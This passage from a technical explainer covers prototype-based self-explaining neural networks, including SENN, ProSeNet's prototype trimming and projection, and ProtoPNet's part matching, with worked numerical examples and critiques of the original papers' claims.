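# Prototype-Based Self-Explaining Neural Networks: Explaining a Prediction by Selected Parts of the Input and Similar Training Examples

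## What is a prototype explanation, and when does a network explain itself?

A prototype-based neural network classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of prototypes, which are reference cases it learns from training data. The comparison both produces the prediction and explains it. For example, the network might classify a review as negative because it resembles other negative reviews. Researchers have built such networks for photographs, customer reviews, heart recordings, vehicle fault logs and protein sequences, but most of the work is on photographs. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 on networks that compare parts of inputs, of which 42 dealt with images and two with text. It also found that such networks had not yet become a competitive alternative to methods that explain an ordinary network after training.

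In artificial intelligence, case-based reasoning means solving a new problem with the known solutions of similar past ones. The approach is much older than deep learning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the subject, gives the example of an ornithologist who compares a bird's markings with those of known species. The classic algorithm, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k training examples closest to the new case and takes a majority vote of their labels. It needs many distance calculations, and the closest examples may be poor representatives of their class. Prototype methods avoid both problems by comparing the new case with a short list of representative cases. In learning vector quantization, an early version by Teuvo Kohonen, training moves the nearest prototype towards a training example if they share a class and away from it otherwise.

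### One review, explained three ways

Suppose a network has to label the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as positive or negative. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this sentence to demonstrate ProSeNet, a prototype network for sequences, which labelled it negative. An explanation could highlight the words "extremely slow". This shows the reader where the evidence is, but not why those words count as evidence. Another explanation could show a whole negative review from the training data as a precedent, but that review may also mention the parking, the dessert and the waiter, and the reader has to guess which of them matters. A third could match a phrase from the input with a phrase from the training data, such as "service is extremely slow" with "service is really slow". This shows both where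 the evidence is and a precedent for it, but it is harder to build because the network must learn which phrase to select as well as what to compare it with.

These comparisons all use vectors rather than the words themselves. An encoder, the part of the network that takes in the input, turns the review into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector can be pictured as a point in a space called the latent space. Training moves the points until inputs with the same label tend to lie close together. Distance in latent space therefore reflects what was useful for the task, and may not match a person's sense of likeness. A prototype is another point in this space, and a similarity score turns its distance from the input into a number that is high when the two are close.

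ProSeNet's similarity scores run from 0 to 1. The pizza review scored 0.69 against the prototype "good food but worst service" and 0.30 against "service is really slow". The first score is higher because the encoder compresses the whole review into one vector, and the review, including its praise, has more in common with the prototype that also mentions good food. Someone looking for the complaint about slowness might rank the two prototypes the other way round.

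From the scores to the prediction is a short step. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, write the general recipe as a weighted sum:

score for a class = w₁·sim(z, p₁) + w₂·sim(z, p₂) + … + wₘ·sim(z, pₘ)

Here z is the encoded input, p₁ to pₘ are the prototypes, and each weight w sets how much similarity to its prototype counts for the class.

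Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. This loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand the prototypes, so designers add penalty terms that grow when the network has some unwanted property. A constant, usually written λ, sets how much each penalty counts relative to accuracy.

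### Explaining afterwards or along the way

In post-hoc explanation, a separate procedure probes a finished network's inputs, outputs or internal values and produces, for example, a heat map over the words. A self-explaining model's architecture produces the explanation together with the prediction. Ji and colleagues list other names for the same idea, including "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable". They sort such networks by the form of their explanations: attributions to input features, transparent mathematical functions, concepts, prototypes and logical rules.

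A post-hoc explanation can mislead because it comes from a separate modelling step with its own assumptions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, warn that it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one classification, none of them the real reason. Their example is activation maximisation, a search for the input image that most strongly activates some part of a network. Without constraints, the search tends to produce grey images that mean little to people. Researchers then add constraints that favour natural-looking images, so the result reflects those constraints as well as the network's computation.

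Readers cannot tell from an explanation's appearance whether it is post-hoc. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) surveys explanation by example for networks that never used those examples to predict. The architectural boundary is not sharp either. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) argues that ordinary convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, already have a structure analogous to that of self-explainable models, and that explanations can be derived from, for example, the weights of the final layer.

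A network can also make one step of its computation understandable but not the next. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built a text classifier in 2016 that selects some words of the input and predicts from those. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, object that a complex network still processes the selected words, so the reader learns which words the model used but not how it used them. When calling a model self-explaining, it therefore helps to specify which part of its computation is explained.

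### Concepts and relevances: the SENN template

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave the field a general template, the self-explaining neural network or SENN. They start from linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. People can read such a model because each feature xᵢ means something, each coefficient θᵢ gives that feature's pull up or down, and the contributions simply add. Then they loosen it in steps. The coefficients may depend on the input, so that θ becomes θ(x), the output of a deep network. Concepts h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) replace the raw features, since a single pixel is a poor unit of explanation. Finally, an aggregator may replace plain addition, provided that it keeps the contributions separate and never lowers the output when a contribution rises. In the simplest case the aggregator is still a sum:

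f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

The explanation is the list of concept activations hᵢ(x) with their relevances θᵢ(x), and the list should be short. For example, a review classifier might have two concepts, praise for the food and complaints about the service, which the pizza review activates at 0.8 and 0.9. If their relevances are +1 and −2, the output is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so the classifier labels the review negative.

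Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require such an explanation to be explicit, faithful and stable. It is explicit if people can understand it immediately. It is faithful if its relevance scores reflect real importance, which one can test by setting a score to zero and measuring how much the prediction changes. It is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations.

Stability does not come for free, because a deep network computes θ(x) and may change it abruptly. Replace "extremely slow" by "very slow", and let the complaint's activation slip from 0.9 to 0.85. If the relevances jumped to −1 and −0.2, the output would be −0.97, almost what it was before, yet praise for the food would now count against the restaurant. SENN's remedy is a penalty term in the training loss:

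‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how the output changes as each input value changes, and the matrix Jₕ(x) measures how the concepts change. When the aggregator is a sum and the relevances are constant, the chain rule makes ∇ₓf(x) equal to θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x). If the relevances vary with the input, the two differ by Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇ₓθᵢ(x), which is the change in the output due to changing relevances. Keeping this difference small makes the model behave, near each input, like a linear model of the concepts with the relevances as fixed coefficients.

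Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this a proxy condition. It can miss shifts in different relevances that cancel in the sum. The shifts in the pizza example nearly cancel, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.02. In their experiments the penalty still made explanations steadier, and accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, fell only from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its heaviest setting.

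The template doesn't show how the relevances were computed. A reader learns that the complaint had a relevance of −2, but not why. In the original experiments, the network that computed the relevances was always more complex than the one that computed the concepts, so the explanation left out much of the computation.

The concepts can be just as obscure. When no expert supplies them, SENN learns them with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder rebuilds it. A sparsity penalty keeps the number of active concepts low. The result is a few unnamed numbers, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the training examples that activate each concept most strongly, and the viewer works out what those examples have in common. On MNIST, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes and another for stylised 2s.

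Concepts learned without supervision, as in SENN, have no guarantee of matching human ones, according to *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022). The paper cites a proof that purely unsupervised learning cannot reliably separate the factors that generated the data, and adds that sparsity alone does not keep out meaningless features. A small test gave mixed results. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) describes a SENN with five learned concepts on MNIST, and correlates their relevances with four human concepts. One learned concept matched vertical lines (correlation 0.71), one matched horizontal lines (0.71) and one matched loops (0.57). The other two matched none of the four, though they might have matched human concepts that were not tested.

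Digits are an easy case for SENN. *C-SENN* (2022) reports that SENN's concepts become harder to interpret in settings such as driving scenes, and Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, judge that the original version lacked accuracy and did not extend to data more complex than MNIST. Their version scales to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, partly by giving up relevances that depend on the input. Each feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all, and this assignment is the same for every input. Each class uses about five features.

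### A network that draws its prototypes

In a network published at the AAAI conference in 2018, Li and colleagues had already made concepts understandable in another way, by defining each one as the distance to a prototype. In SENN's notation, hⱼ(x) is that distance and θⱼ is a constant, so a concept's relevance cannot change abruptly between similar inputs.

Their network begins with an autoencoder, which on MNIST compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a code of 40 numbers. Fifteen prototype vectors, also of 40 numbers each, start at random positions in this latent space and move during training. For a new image with code z, the prototype layer computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² to every prototype. A weight matrix turns the fifteen distances into ten class scores, and a final step converts these into probabilities. Because the prototypes are in the same space as the encoded images,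 the decoder can turn them into images too. Most of these look like ordinary handwritten digits, including three 6s with differently shaped loops.

In one worked example, the input is a 6. Its three smallest distances are to the three prototypical 6s, and the network assigns class 6 a probability of 99.99%. Class 6 gets the highest score because the other classes' scores are lowered more, not because resemblance to those 6s raises its own. The layer outputs distances, so the weights that matter are large and negative. For example, the prototypical 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, so an image far from it gets a much lower score for that class.

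The drawing also doesn't always reveal a prototype's role. One prototype looks like a 2, but its negative weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) are stronger than its weight for 2 (−2.69), so anyone who saw only the picture would misjudge what the prototype does. Li and colleagues say only that their model lets people "partially trace" the path to a classification.

The training loss has four terms:

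E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E measures classification error and R measures how badly the decoder rebuilds its inputs. The remaining terms tie the prototypes to the data. With z₁ to zₙ for the encoded training examples, they are:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − zᵢ‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖²

R₁ penalises the distance from each prototype to its nearest training example. This keeps prototypes close to real data, where the decoder can decode them into something sensible. Ming and colleagues later named it the evidence term. R₂ penalises the distance from each training example to its nearest prototype. Ming and colleagues call this the clustering term, because it gathers the examples around the prototypes and forces the prototypes to spread out and cover the data.

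Li and colleagues showed what each term does by removing it from a network that classified pictures of cars by viewing angle. Without the evidence term, the drawn prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without the clustering term, the prototypes covered the data poorly and some resembled each other. With both terms, the network lost little accuracy, reaching 99.22% on MNIST compared with 99.23% for a plain convolutional network.

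This design depends on how well its decoder turns prototypes into something a person can understand. The car prototypes all came out in the same average colour, which Li and colleagues take to mean that colour does not matter for judging an angle. They may well be right, but the viewer sees a generic car and has no training image to check it against. Decoding is more likely to fail for text. A blurred car is still recognisable, but Ming and colleagues warn that a decoder may fail to turn a prototype vector into a meaningful sequence at all. A prototype network for reviews therefore needs another way to show its prototypes.

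It also needs something smaller than a whole review to compare. *This looks like what?* reserves the word prototype, strictly speaking, for a whole object and calls the pieces prototypical parts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* illustrates the need for parts with a recipe for strawberry cheesecake. The topping follows a known recipe for strawberry pancakes and the rest follows a plain cheesecake, so no single known recipe matches the whole. Similarly, the praise in the pizza review resembles some training reviews and the complaint resembles others. Li and colleagues noted that one could combine their prototypes with networks that extract parts of the input. For the pizza review, such a network would have to learn to separate the praise from the complaint.

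## How does ProSeNet explain a sequence by comparing it with trimmed training examples?

ProSeNet, Ming and colleagues' network, works on sequences, which are ordered lists of events such as the words of a review, the fault codes in a car's log or the amino acids of a protein. It borrows its prototype layer from Li and colleagues' digit classifier but leaves out the decoder that draws the prototypes. Each prototype is instead a real training sequence, often with some of its events cut out.

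### From a sequence to a prediction

ProSeNet's encoder is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one event at a time. After each event, it computes a new vector, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the event. Ming and colleagues use long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a variant with learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. Most of their LSTMs are bidirectional, so a second pass reads the sequence backwards. The final hidden state becomes e, the vector for the whole sequence.

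The prototype layer then compares e with k stored vectors, p₁ to pₖ, and gives each one a similarity score:

aᵢ = exp(−‖e − pᵢ‖²)

If e equals the prototype, the squared distance is 0 and the score is 1. The score falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a distance of 2.

A weight matrix W turns the similarities into class scores, z = Wa. It has one row for each class and one column for each prototype, and none of its entries may be negative. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

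Because of the exponential and the non-negative weights, resemblance to a prototype in ProSeNet can only raise a class's score, and by at most the prototype's weight for that class. This makes the result easier to interpret than in the digit classifier, where the winning class was the one whose score fell least.

For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", Ming and colleagues list two prototypes with their similarities and weights. The squared distances and contributions follow from those numbers:

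| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.37 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

Together they add about 1.78 to the score for "negative". Over four-fifths of that comes from the first prototype, because it is closer to the review and has nearly twice the weight. Ming and colleagues interpret the weight as the model's confidence in the prototype's label.

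The two rows alone don't determine the probability, because softmax also uses the score for "positive", which the explanation leaves out. If these two prototypes supplied the whole score for "negative", the network would give "negative" a probability of 78% if the score for "positive" were 0.5, but only 57% if it were 1.5.

A short list can also leave out many small contributions that add up. A single prototype at a distance of 2 adds almost nothing, but a hundred of them, each with a weight of 1, would add about 1.8, as much as the two prototypes in the table. The list therefore explains the score accurately only if the remaining similarities are close to zero.

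### The training loss

Ming and colleagues train the encoder, the prototypes and the weights together by minimising a loss with five terms. In the notation of Li and colleagues' network, it is:

E + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃D + λ₄‖W‖₁

The first three terms carry over from that network. E measures classification error, the evidence term R₁ keeps prototypes near training sequences, and the clustering term R₂ keeps training sequences near prototypes. The only change is that R₁ and R₂ are sums instead of averages. ProSeNet drops the reconstruction term R because it has no decoder to train.

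D is a diversity penalty, which grows when two prototypes lie too close together. The last term, ‖W‖₁, adds up the sizes of all the weights. It pushes them towards zero, so a prototype keeps a weight for a class only if that weight reduces the classification error by enough to outweigh the added penalty. Without this term, a prototype could have moderate weights for several classes, and a reader would struggle to say what it stood for. Ming and colleagues want each prototype to have a single meaning and the contributions simply to add up.

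The constants λ₁ to λ₄ differ between datasets. For proteins, Ming and colleagues set the clustering term's constant to zero, which removes the term. Computing the evidence term exactly would require encoding the whole training set at every step, so they approximate it by searching for the nearest sequence only within the current mini-batch, the small random sample used in that step.

### Projection in place of a decoder

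Training moves the prototype vectors to lower the loss, and they usually end up at points that don't correspond to any actual sequence. Decoding these vectors into text works poorly because there is no sentence halfway between "great food" and "slow service". Ming and colleagues add that training a decoder along with the rest of the network would take a lot of computation.

They use projection instead. In its basic form, this step finds the training sequence whose encoding lies nearest to the prototype and moves the prototype onto that encoding:

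pᵢ ← the encoded training sequence e that minimises ‖e − pᵢ‖

Searching the training set is slow, so ProSeNet projects its prototypes only every four epochs, or passes through the training data. Between projections, ordinary training moves the vectors freely. The evidence term has already drawn each prototype towards real data, so projection should move it only slightly and have little effect on the predictions.

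After a projection, a reader can look up the exact sequence that a prototype represents. The next training step breaks this match because it changes both the encoder and the prototype vectors. The displayed text is the text that the finished network uses only if training ends with a projection or with the prototypes held fixed.

Projection guarantees that each prototype matches a real training example, but the nearest training review may be atypical, and even a suitable review often contains irrelevant words. Ming and colleagues therefore extended projection so that it can also shorten the sequence it finds.

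### How a prototype loses its extra words

The extended projection searches the training sequences and all their subsequences. A subsequence keeps the original order but may leave out any events, so it need not be a continuous phrase. In the published formula, r stands for the encoder:

seqᵢ = the subsequence seq that minimises ‖r(seq) − pᵢ‖

pᵢ ← r(seqᵢ)

The second line means trimming changes the model as well as the display. The prototype vector becomes the encoding of the shortened text, so the deleted words no longer affect the comparison.

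Ming and colleagues say they prefer shorter prototypes and define a symbol for a subsequence's effective length, but this formula contains only the distance. The patent on the model, *System and method for interpretable sequence and time-series data modeling* (2023), has the same discrepancy. Perhaps the printed version accidentally omits a length term. If the formula is correct as printed, length has no separate effect, and the search deletes a word only when the remaining words lie closer to the prototype vector.

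A length term would remove a filler word such as "really" from a prototype even if this moved the encoding slightly further from the vector, whereas the printed formula keeps the word. Neither version directly tests whether a word matters for the prediction, although Ming and colleagues describe the result as the critical events.

Checking every subsequence is impractical for all but the shortest sequences. Each of the T events in a sequence can be kept or removed, which gives 2ᵀ possibilities, so the work for N training sequences grows as O(2ᵀN). A 24-word review has about 16.8 million subsequences, each of which needs its own pass through the encoder, and there are tens of thousands of reviews.

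ProSeNet instead uses beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step. Ming and colleagues set this number, the beam width w, to 3. The search starts with the three complete training sequences closest to the prototype vector. At each step, it tries every way of deleting one event from any of the current candidates and keeps the three results closest to the prototype vector. According to the patent, the search stops when the sequences cannot get any shorter or when no deletion improves on the current candidates.

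In an invented example, the training review closest to the prototype vector is "the soup was really very cold", at a distance of 0.50. Deleting "cold" increases the distance to 1.30, so the search discards that candidate. The three best deletions give "the soup was very cold" (0.41), "the soup was really cold" (0.42) and "soup was really very cold" (0.44). The best candidate in the next round is "soup was very cold" (0.35), followed by "soup was cold" (0.31) in the round after that. Every further deletion increases the distance, with "soup cold" at 0.38, so the search stops. The network then stores the encoding of "soup was cold" as its prototype.

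For a 24-word review, the first round tests 24 deletions for each candidate, or 72 in total. Even continuing to the last word would mean testing about 900 strings instead of millions. Ming and colleagues give the total computational complexity as O(wT²N). Because this grows with the square of the sequence length, *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) concludes that the method may be practical only for shorter sequences. But Ming and colleagues applied it to proteins of up to 512 amino acids.

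This faster search can miss a better answer. Suppose a review ends with "not good at all". Deleting only "at" leaves "not good all", and deleting only "all" leaves "not good at". If both phrases lie further from the prototype than the original, the search stops before trying "not good", even if that would lie closer. In the experiments, trimming still shortened the prototypes without a significant loss of accuracy.

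### Prototypes for cars, reviews, proteins and heartbeats

The vehicle data consisted of about 12,000 fault histories with 393 different trouble codes. Each event in a history is one or more faults that appeared at the same time. The histories averaged only 2.31 events, so there was little to trim. Ming and colleagues trained a network with 100 prototypes to estimate the risk of 92 common faults. A car can develop several faults, so they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each fault its own probability.

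In their example, the codes P030X and P0420 keep recurring in a car's history. The network gives a risk of 0.17 for P2187, a fuel-system fault the car has not yet had. Ming and colleagues call this risk relatively high. Three prototypes match different aspects of the history, and all point to P2187. A mechanic could use them as precedents, because other cars with similar histories went on to develop this fault.

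The formula z = Wa also cannot produce a risk of 0.17 on its own. With non-negative weights, z is never below zero, and a sigmoid turns zero into 0.5. The network must therefore also subtract something, presumably a constant for each fault, which would affect the prediction but not appear in the explanation.

Ming and colleagues used 106,000 short restaurant reviews from Yelp, with the star ratings as labels. They started with 100 prototypes for the two-class task and 200 for the five-class task. The published examples show each prototype's full review, with the words kept after trimming in capitals. Some prototypes are common short phrases with a clear sentiment. Others capture a pattern across the whole sentence, such as praise that turns into complaint after "but". One consists of several brief compliments that end in exclamation marks, which Ming and colleagues identify as a typical way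 to express enthusiasm. The reviews nearest to a prototype may use different words, because the network compares encodings rather than text.

Capturing this range of patterns is a strength of the recurrent encoder. "Good food but worst service" is negative partly because of its word order, which a list of separate words would lose.

The protein experiment shows that a prototype's usefulness depends on the reader. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, and biologists group proteins into families that have a common ancestor and usually similar functions. Ming and colleagues trained a network with 200 prototypes to recognise the 100 largest families in a public database. They show a prototype for the family uL29 beside test proteins that share stretches of its sequence. A layperson would see only strings of letters, but a biologist could check whether the family is known to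 preserve the shared stretches.

Heartbeats, unlike the other data, are continuous signals. Ming and colleagues fed the electrical readings directly to the encoder. They did not trim the prototypes, because deleting single readings would have changed the timing of a beat, which doctors look at. The researchers started with 30 prototypes and removed those whose largest weight was less than a tenth of the largest weight in the matrix, which left 23.

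One of the remaining prototypes is a junctional escape beat, with a long flat line where a beat is missing. Another is a premature ventricular contraction, with a strong contraction followed by a long pause. Two independent cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful, which is better evidence than the authors' own reading of the restaurant reviews. However, the published pictures show only some of the 23 prototypes.

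### The new input stays whole

ProSeNet trims its prototypes but not the input it classifies, so it does not identify which part of a new review resembles a prototype. The pizza review's score of 0.69 could reflect the complaint about service, the praise for the food, the shift at "but" or some mixture, because the calculation does not divide the score among the words.

ProSeNet compares the whole input sequence with prototypes, which can be subsequences of training sequences. The published figures can give the impression that it also matches parts of the input, because they highlight similar patterns in the prototypes and in neighbouring sequences, but Ming and colleagues added those highlights by hand. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* also wrongly describes ProSeNet as comparing subsequences of the input with prototypical subsequences.

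With a short input, the reader can often work out which parts of the input and prototype match. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, give the example of "The food is very delicious!" and the prototype "Great food!", which are obviously similar. They contrast this with a ten-sentence review that mentions a long wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. If the matching prototype also covers several subjects, the reader cannot tell which of them produced the similarity. Ming and colleagues had kept only reviews under 25 words because short texts are easier to read and compare, so their examples provide little evidence of how well the explanations work for longer documents. Hong and colleagues addressed the problem with longer texts by matching each sentence of the input to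 its own prototype.

Another remedy is to keep the whole-text comparison and look for the important words afterwards. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) object that earlier prototype models for text, including ProSeNet, cannot show which words in a sentence matter. In their own model, they delete the input word whose removal most lowers the similarity to the prototype, and repeat this step to delete up to ten words in all. They then highlight the smallest set of deleted words that accounts for at least 75% of the total fall in similarity. They do the same with the words of the prototype, so its highlighted words can change from one input to the next.

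This procedure resembles ProSeNet's trimming in reverse, because it searches for the deletions that most reduce a sequence's similarity to the prototype, while trimming searches for those that increase it. It is also a post-hoc explanation, as Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge, and it is slow. For the eight-word pizza review, removing every word in turn would require 36 extra passes through the encoder for a single prototype.

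## How does a network match one part of an input to one part of a training example?

Fanconi and colleagues had to search for the words that produced a match because their model compares whole texts. A network that keeps a separate vector for each part of the input avoids this search. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented such a network for photographs, called ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Its explanations have the form "this bird's head looks like that woodpecker's head".

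ProtoPNet builds on Li and colleagues' digit classifier, whose decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet has no decoder and shows patches of real training images. An early version of it was public before Ming and colleagues' ProSeNet, and Chen and colleagues write that ProSeNet drew on it.

### From a photograph to a grid of vectors

ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Successive layers combine these responses into more complex patterns and lower the resolution. ProtoPNet keeps track of where each pattern occurred, whereas many image classifiers lose this information by averaging the responses over all positions. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

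A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can compare it with any single cell. For a dataset of 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, or 2,000 in all. The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a cell equals the prototype. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.21 for an exact match, 4.61 when d² is 0.01, 2.40 when it is 0.1 and 0.69 when it is 1. ProSeNet's formula gives 1, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.37 for the same distances. ProtoPNet therefore gives a near-perfect match a much higher score than a good one.

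For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This maximum measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the image, so a head counts equally in the corner and in the centre, and a second match doesn't raise it. For each class, a linear layer then multiplies each prototype's maximum by a weight and adds up the results, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

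### A worked example

Suppose a network represents its input as a 2 by 2 grid of cells, each with a vector of two numbers, and has one prototype for each of two species. Prototype 1 is the head of species A, with the vector (0.9, 0.1). Prototype 2 is the wing of species B, with the vector (0.3, 1.0).

| Cell | Vector | d² to prototype 1 | Similarity | d² to prototype 2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
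| Top left | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | **4.61** | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Top right | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32 | 1.42 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Bottom left | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.10 | **2.40** |
| Bottom right | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The network keeps the two scores in bold. Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other:

species A: 4.6 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 3.4

species B: 2.4 − 0.5 × 4.6 = 0.1

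Softmax gives species A a probability of 96%. The explanation is that the top left of the image closely resembles the head of species A, while the bottom left somewhat resembles the wing of species B.

In a real example from Chen and colleagues, the photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The wing contributes 4.950 points and a third match contributes 4.310. The species scores 32.736 points in total, compared with 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The published score sheet shows only the three largest contributions for each species. For the red-bellied woodpecker, these make up just over half of the total, and the rest comes from weaker matches.

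### Three stages of training

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 and −0.5, as in the invented example. The loss combines classification error with a cluster cost, which draws the parts of an image towards prototypes of its own class, and a separation cost, which pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. The negative weights have a similar effect, because if part of a sparrow looks like a woodpecker prototype, the score for the sparrow class falls and the classification error rises. Training therefore favours prototypes that are characteristic of one species.

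The second stage is projection, which ProSeNet also uses. ProtoPNet moves each prototype to the nearest cell vector from the training images of the prototype's class. This search is much easier than ProSeNet's because an image has only 49 cells, so the network can check them all. According to Chen and colleagues, projection does not increase the time complexity of training.

The third stage refits the last layer while the encoder and the prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues add this penalty to avoid arguments such as "this is species A because it lacks the wing of species B". In the invented example, setting these weights to 0 would lower the probability of species A from 96% to 90%, but the explanation would then contain only positive evidence. Refitting the last layer is a convex optimisation problem,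 so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

Training can repeat the whole cycle. The third stage changes only the weights, so every prototype in the finished network is still exactly the vector of a real training patch.

### When does projection leave a prediction unchanged?

Projection moves the prototypes after the network has learned to classify with them, so it could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. It concerns an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, b is its position before projection, a is its position afterwards, and z is the cell of the image closest to b. The theorem has these conditions:

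- The cell z is also the image's closest cell to a.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class.
- There is a number δ between 0 and 1 such that every prototype of the correct class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- For the same δ, every prototype of another class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).

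Under these conditions, projection lowers the score of the correct class by at most

Δ = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and raises the score of any other class by at most the same amount. If the correct class leads by at least 2Δ before projection, the prediction stays the same.

The last two conditions limit how far the prototypes may move. With δ at 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 22% of its distance to the image's closest cell. A prototype of any other class may move by up to 18% of its distance to the closest cell, minus √ε. For each prototype of its class, the image must also have a cell within a distance of 0.71. A photo of a bird from behind might not meet this condition if one of the prototypes is a beak.

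The theorem covers only images that the network classified correctly with very high confidence, though *This Looks Like That* describes this as "some confidence". For any δ between 0 and 1, the product (1+δ)(2−δ) is greater than 2, so Δ stays large even if the prototypes hardly move. With ten prototypes per class, the correct class must lead by at least 20 log 2, or about 13.9 points. After softmax, such a lead makes the correct class about a million times as probable as the runner-up. Some images do reach this level, such as the one for which the red-bellied woodpecker led the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.9 points.

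The theorem also requires the weights for other classes to be 0, but they are still −0.5 when projection takes place in the first cycle of training. Predictions may stay the same after projection even when the theorem's conditions are not met, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Drawing a matched cell on the image

The network matches a prototype to one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, which a viewer cannot see. To show the match on the photograph, Chen and colleagues enlarge the map of the prototype's 49 similarity scores to the photograph's size. They use cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the known points. They then draw the smallest rectangle around all pixels in the top 5% of the enlarged map. They obtain the prototype's picture in the same way, from the training image that supplied it.

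The rectangle is therefore larger than the cell that produced the score. Five percent of the photograph is about 2,500 pixels, while one cell covers 1,024. The heat map's smooth shading also adds detail that the network never computed. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any gradient in the heat map probably comes from enlarging it.

A more serious problem is that the drawing is accurate only if a cell in the top left of the grid describes just the top left of the photograph. Convolution keeps the layout of the image, but each layer widens the area that feeds into a cell. By the last layers, a cell's score may depend on the entire image, according to *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). A rectangle around a bird's head could therefore mark a score that also depends on the branch below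 it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes this reliance on the similarity map as a key disadvantage, and instead uses a method that traces the score back through the network's layers.

Elhadri and colleagues give the three usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. The third needs evidence, because viewers judge whether a part is meaningful from a visualization that may show the wrong pixels.

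Later image networks are mostly variations on this design. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes versions in which classes share prototypes, parts move relative to one another, or a decision tree organises the comparisons.

### Segments of a sequence

The same approach works for sequences if the network compares short segments instead of image patches. *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents such a network, SCNpro. Its filters slide along the sequence and turn each fixed-length window into a vector. With a window of three words, the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" has six segments, so the praise in "pizza is good" and the complaint in "is extremely slow" have separate vectors.

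SCNpro uses several window lengths at once and keeps separate prototypes for each, because vectors from different window lengths are not comparable. It measures similarity with ProSeNet's formula and keeps the maximum over all segments for each prototype, as ProtoPNet does. The weights cannot be negative, and there is no additional constant. For a negative restaurant review, Ni and colleagues report these matches:

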